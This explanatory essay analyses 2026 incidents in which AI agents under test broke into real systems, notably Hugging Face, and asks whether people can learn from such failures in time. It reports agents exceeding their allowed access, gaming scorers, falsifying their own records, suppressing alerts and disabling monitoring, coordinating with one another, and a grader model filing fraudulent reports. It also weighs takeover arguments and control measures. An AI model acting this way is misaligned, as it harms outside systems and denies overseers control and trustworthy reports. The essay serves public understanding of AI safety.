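Both figures assume independent choices, but the agents' choices were not independent, because most of the attackers ran on the same model and they influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

People could still stop the tests, and OpenAI began doing so on the day it noticed. This worked because the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and would not have worked on a copy of the model weights somewhere else.

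Unlike the faulty computer chip of 1980, an AI agent may try to hide its errors. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small trials. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites a more worrying October report, in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

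AI agents can search for a way around an obstacle, unlike the fires that a warhead's strong link is designed to withstand. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI rebuilt the software service the agents had been using to communicate. This wiped their message board, although the people in charge did not yet know how important the board was. The agents had a new one the day the rebuilt service came into use. OpenAI could have removed the service, but the agents needed it to install software for their work, so the company faced its own version of the always/never dilemma.

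Threats are not much use against agents either. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes "sacrificial" agents that ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. Developers can train agents to behave better, but training changes what the agents pursue rather than making them afraid.

### Assigned tasks and independent aims

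None of these incidents shows an AI system seeking power for its own sake. Pringle quotes OpenAI's early description of the models as "hyperfocused" on a solution to the test. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete their assigned task. Greenblatt adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior," presumably after the genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

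The distinction matters because an agent that merely goes too far with its task has no reason to spend years behaving well until it can defeat everyone. It may also be easier to correct. Of the tasks the July agents discussed on their message board, 93 per cent had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent that could report a broken task and stop might never have looked for another way to pass.

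However, an agent can be dangerous without having its own aims. Writing about an earlier OpenAI disclosure, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company for pausing and publishing, but he described a model getting around its instructions to finish a task as the most classic alignment failure of all. Some of the July agents also drifted from their tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Access is useful for almost any goal, so an agent with a harmless task can end up taking some of the same steps as one seeking control.

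Training can also reinforce cheating. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), explains that a scoring program that misses the cheating rewards the model anyway, which makes cheating more likely next time. OpenAI's own review supports his explanation, finding that complex cheating became more common during a training run behind the main model in the attack and that the training reinforced it.

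Anthropic's three cases suggest that models may be improving. The oldest model recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected this but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

### Custody of bombs and of AI models

In a September 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, Gibbons compares the handling of AI models with what the American military calls surety, which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and "under positive control". Armed forces keep custody of their weapons, whereas AI companies profit from spreading their models. A president who behaves dangerously can face impeachment or removal, and officers can refuse an illegal order, but Gibbons sees few comparable consequences for an AI executive. She wants more secure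 test environments and thinks it may be necessary to delay releasing more capable models and to limit AI that improves itself.

Gibbons concludes that surety is much easier for nuclear weapons than for AI. This seems right, but the Hugging Face attack doesn't fit her explanation very well. The main model behind the attack was for internal research only, so OpenAI lost control of it without distributing it. She also writes that the agents' task was possible after all, although the attack did not improve their scores.

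Guards at a weapons store mostly have to worry about people. The six warheads that the Air Force lost track of for 36 hours in 2007 did nothing on their own. A company testing an AI agent has to guard against the agent itself while it is running, but also has to let it do enough to make the test worthwhile.

### The case for optimism

An optimist can see these incidents as the start of a process like the one that made flying safe. The damage was limited, and the organisations running the tests found the failures, published embarrassing details and changed how they work.

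OpenAI paused part of its training on models it meant to release and held back its largest planned training run. In late September it paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training and tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They are in a much better position than a leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons on warning, because responding cautiously to a false alarm loses only some computing time.

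Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious runs. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The best evidence for optimism is that existing safeguards would have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. OpenAI ran these tests itself and knew what to look for, so the figures may overstate how well the safeguards work. But they suggest that much of the problem was a failure to use known precautions, which is easier to fix than having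 no precautions to use.

### A failure with no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that failures people survive are poor preparation for the one that matters. Their argument has three steps:

1. Developers can study and correct an AI system only while it is too weak to overpower them.
2. Some later system will be strong enough, and if its aims are wrong, nobody will be able to correct it.
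3. Methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on that one, because it will have options they never had, including one that makes human approval irrelevant.

The methods therefore have to work the first time they face a system that could win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. On their view, people recovered from the July attack because the agents were still too weak to stop them.

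Some people in the industry share part of this worry. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. He thinks the company is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

Critics reply that AI will become more powerful gradually. If each generation is only slightly stronger than the last, then before any system can defeat everyone, people will have studied a similar one that almost could. Smaller disasters would also come first, and people would learn from them what to fix. The 2026 incidents are fairly consistent with this view, since they alarmed companies but did not cripple them.

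AI systems could still change their behaviour suddenly even if their power grows gradually. A system that wanted control and understood its position would have reason to behave well until it could succeed, so its last test before then would look as reassuring as the earlier ones. The July agents attacked when it gained them nothing, so they are not evidence of such patience. This makes the gradual view more plausible for systems like them, but a later system could be more patient.

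Another reply is that AI can help with defence, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their case for resilience. AND Magazine's *Part 2* relays reports that AI helped find two critical flaws in the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. OpenAI credited one of the discoveries to a security firm that had used GPT-5.6 Sol. But agents running on the same model took part in the Hugging Face attack, and the FBI warned in November that criminals were using AI to automate break-ins.

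Using AI to monitor other AI also requires the monitor to be reliable. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. METR later described a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. It is better to find such weaknesses in an exercise than in an attack, but if the monitor and the agent share a flaw, they are not independent layers of protection.

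### Whether people can learn in time

The first condition for learning from a disaster is that the damage is bounded. The failure that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would not meet it. The 2026 incidents do, but they meet the other conditions less well.

Harm has to be prompt and visible, and much of this harm was neither. Forlini counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October, most of them discovered or disclosed by the company months after they happened. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German website, and that OpenAI then admitted it had not made the episode public. When California sued the company on 16 November, it alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but published only 27. IBTimes UK's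 *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

People can also wrongly blame AI. In November the American homeland security secretary relayed a suggestion that superintelligence might have caused failures at airlines, banks and Microsoft. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults.

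The cause of an AI incident is easier to trace than that of many industrial accidents because the agents leave written reasoning behind. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of this reasoning, so many that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that the wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions about its report. American air crash investigators, by contrast, don't need an airline's invitation. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones.

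Even when the cause of a problem is known, the remedy can have side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects that training models to resist malicious instructions may have led to this. Perrow's normal-accident theory predicts that added safeguards can cause this kind of trouble.

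Time is the condition on which the two sides differ most. For earlier technologies, reforms that removed a share r of the danger after each accident steadily made things safer, because an airliner does not become more capable between crashes. If the danger from AI also multiplies by g between one round of reforms and the next, then after n rounds it is

p × [g × (1 − r)]^n

If each round of reform removes a share r of the danger and new models multiply it by g, the danger falls only if g × (1 − r) is less than 1. With invented figures of a fifth removed per round and new models 50 per cent more dangerous, the total grows by a fifth each round and is about six times as large after ten. Gradual progress is therefore not enough if reforms remove danger more slowly than new models add it. Amodei, who was arguing for a slower pace, forecast in September that within six to 12 months a more capable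 swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI staff had already seen forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and this did not lead to an adequate response in time.

The remedy also has to reach everyone who runs AI agents. In August OpenAI identified impossible tasks as a main cause of the July attack. To study how agents react to an impossible task, the research company Trajectory Labs gave them one in October and told them never to give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), about 40 of them probed Epoch AI's real website for confidential information, and some returned to it after the researchers moved the experiment to a copy. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon,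 but Epoch could not confirm this.

No regulator can yet pull a type of AI model from use, as aviation regulators around the world did with the 737 MAX. California is asking a court to order changes at one company, OpenAI, which replies that every major AI developer has the same problem. The state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. An order to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more, but the court would issue it only after a failure that people had survived.
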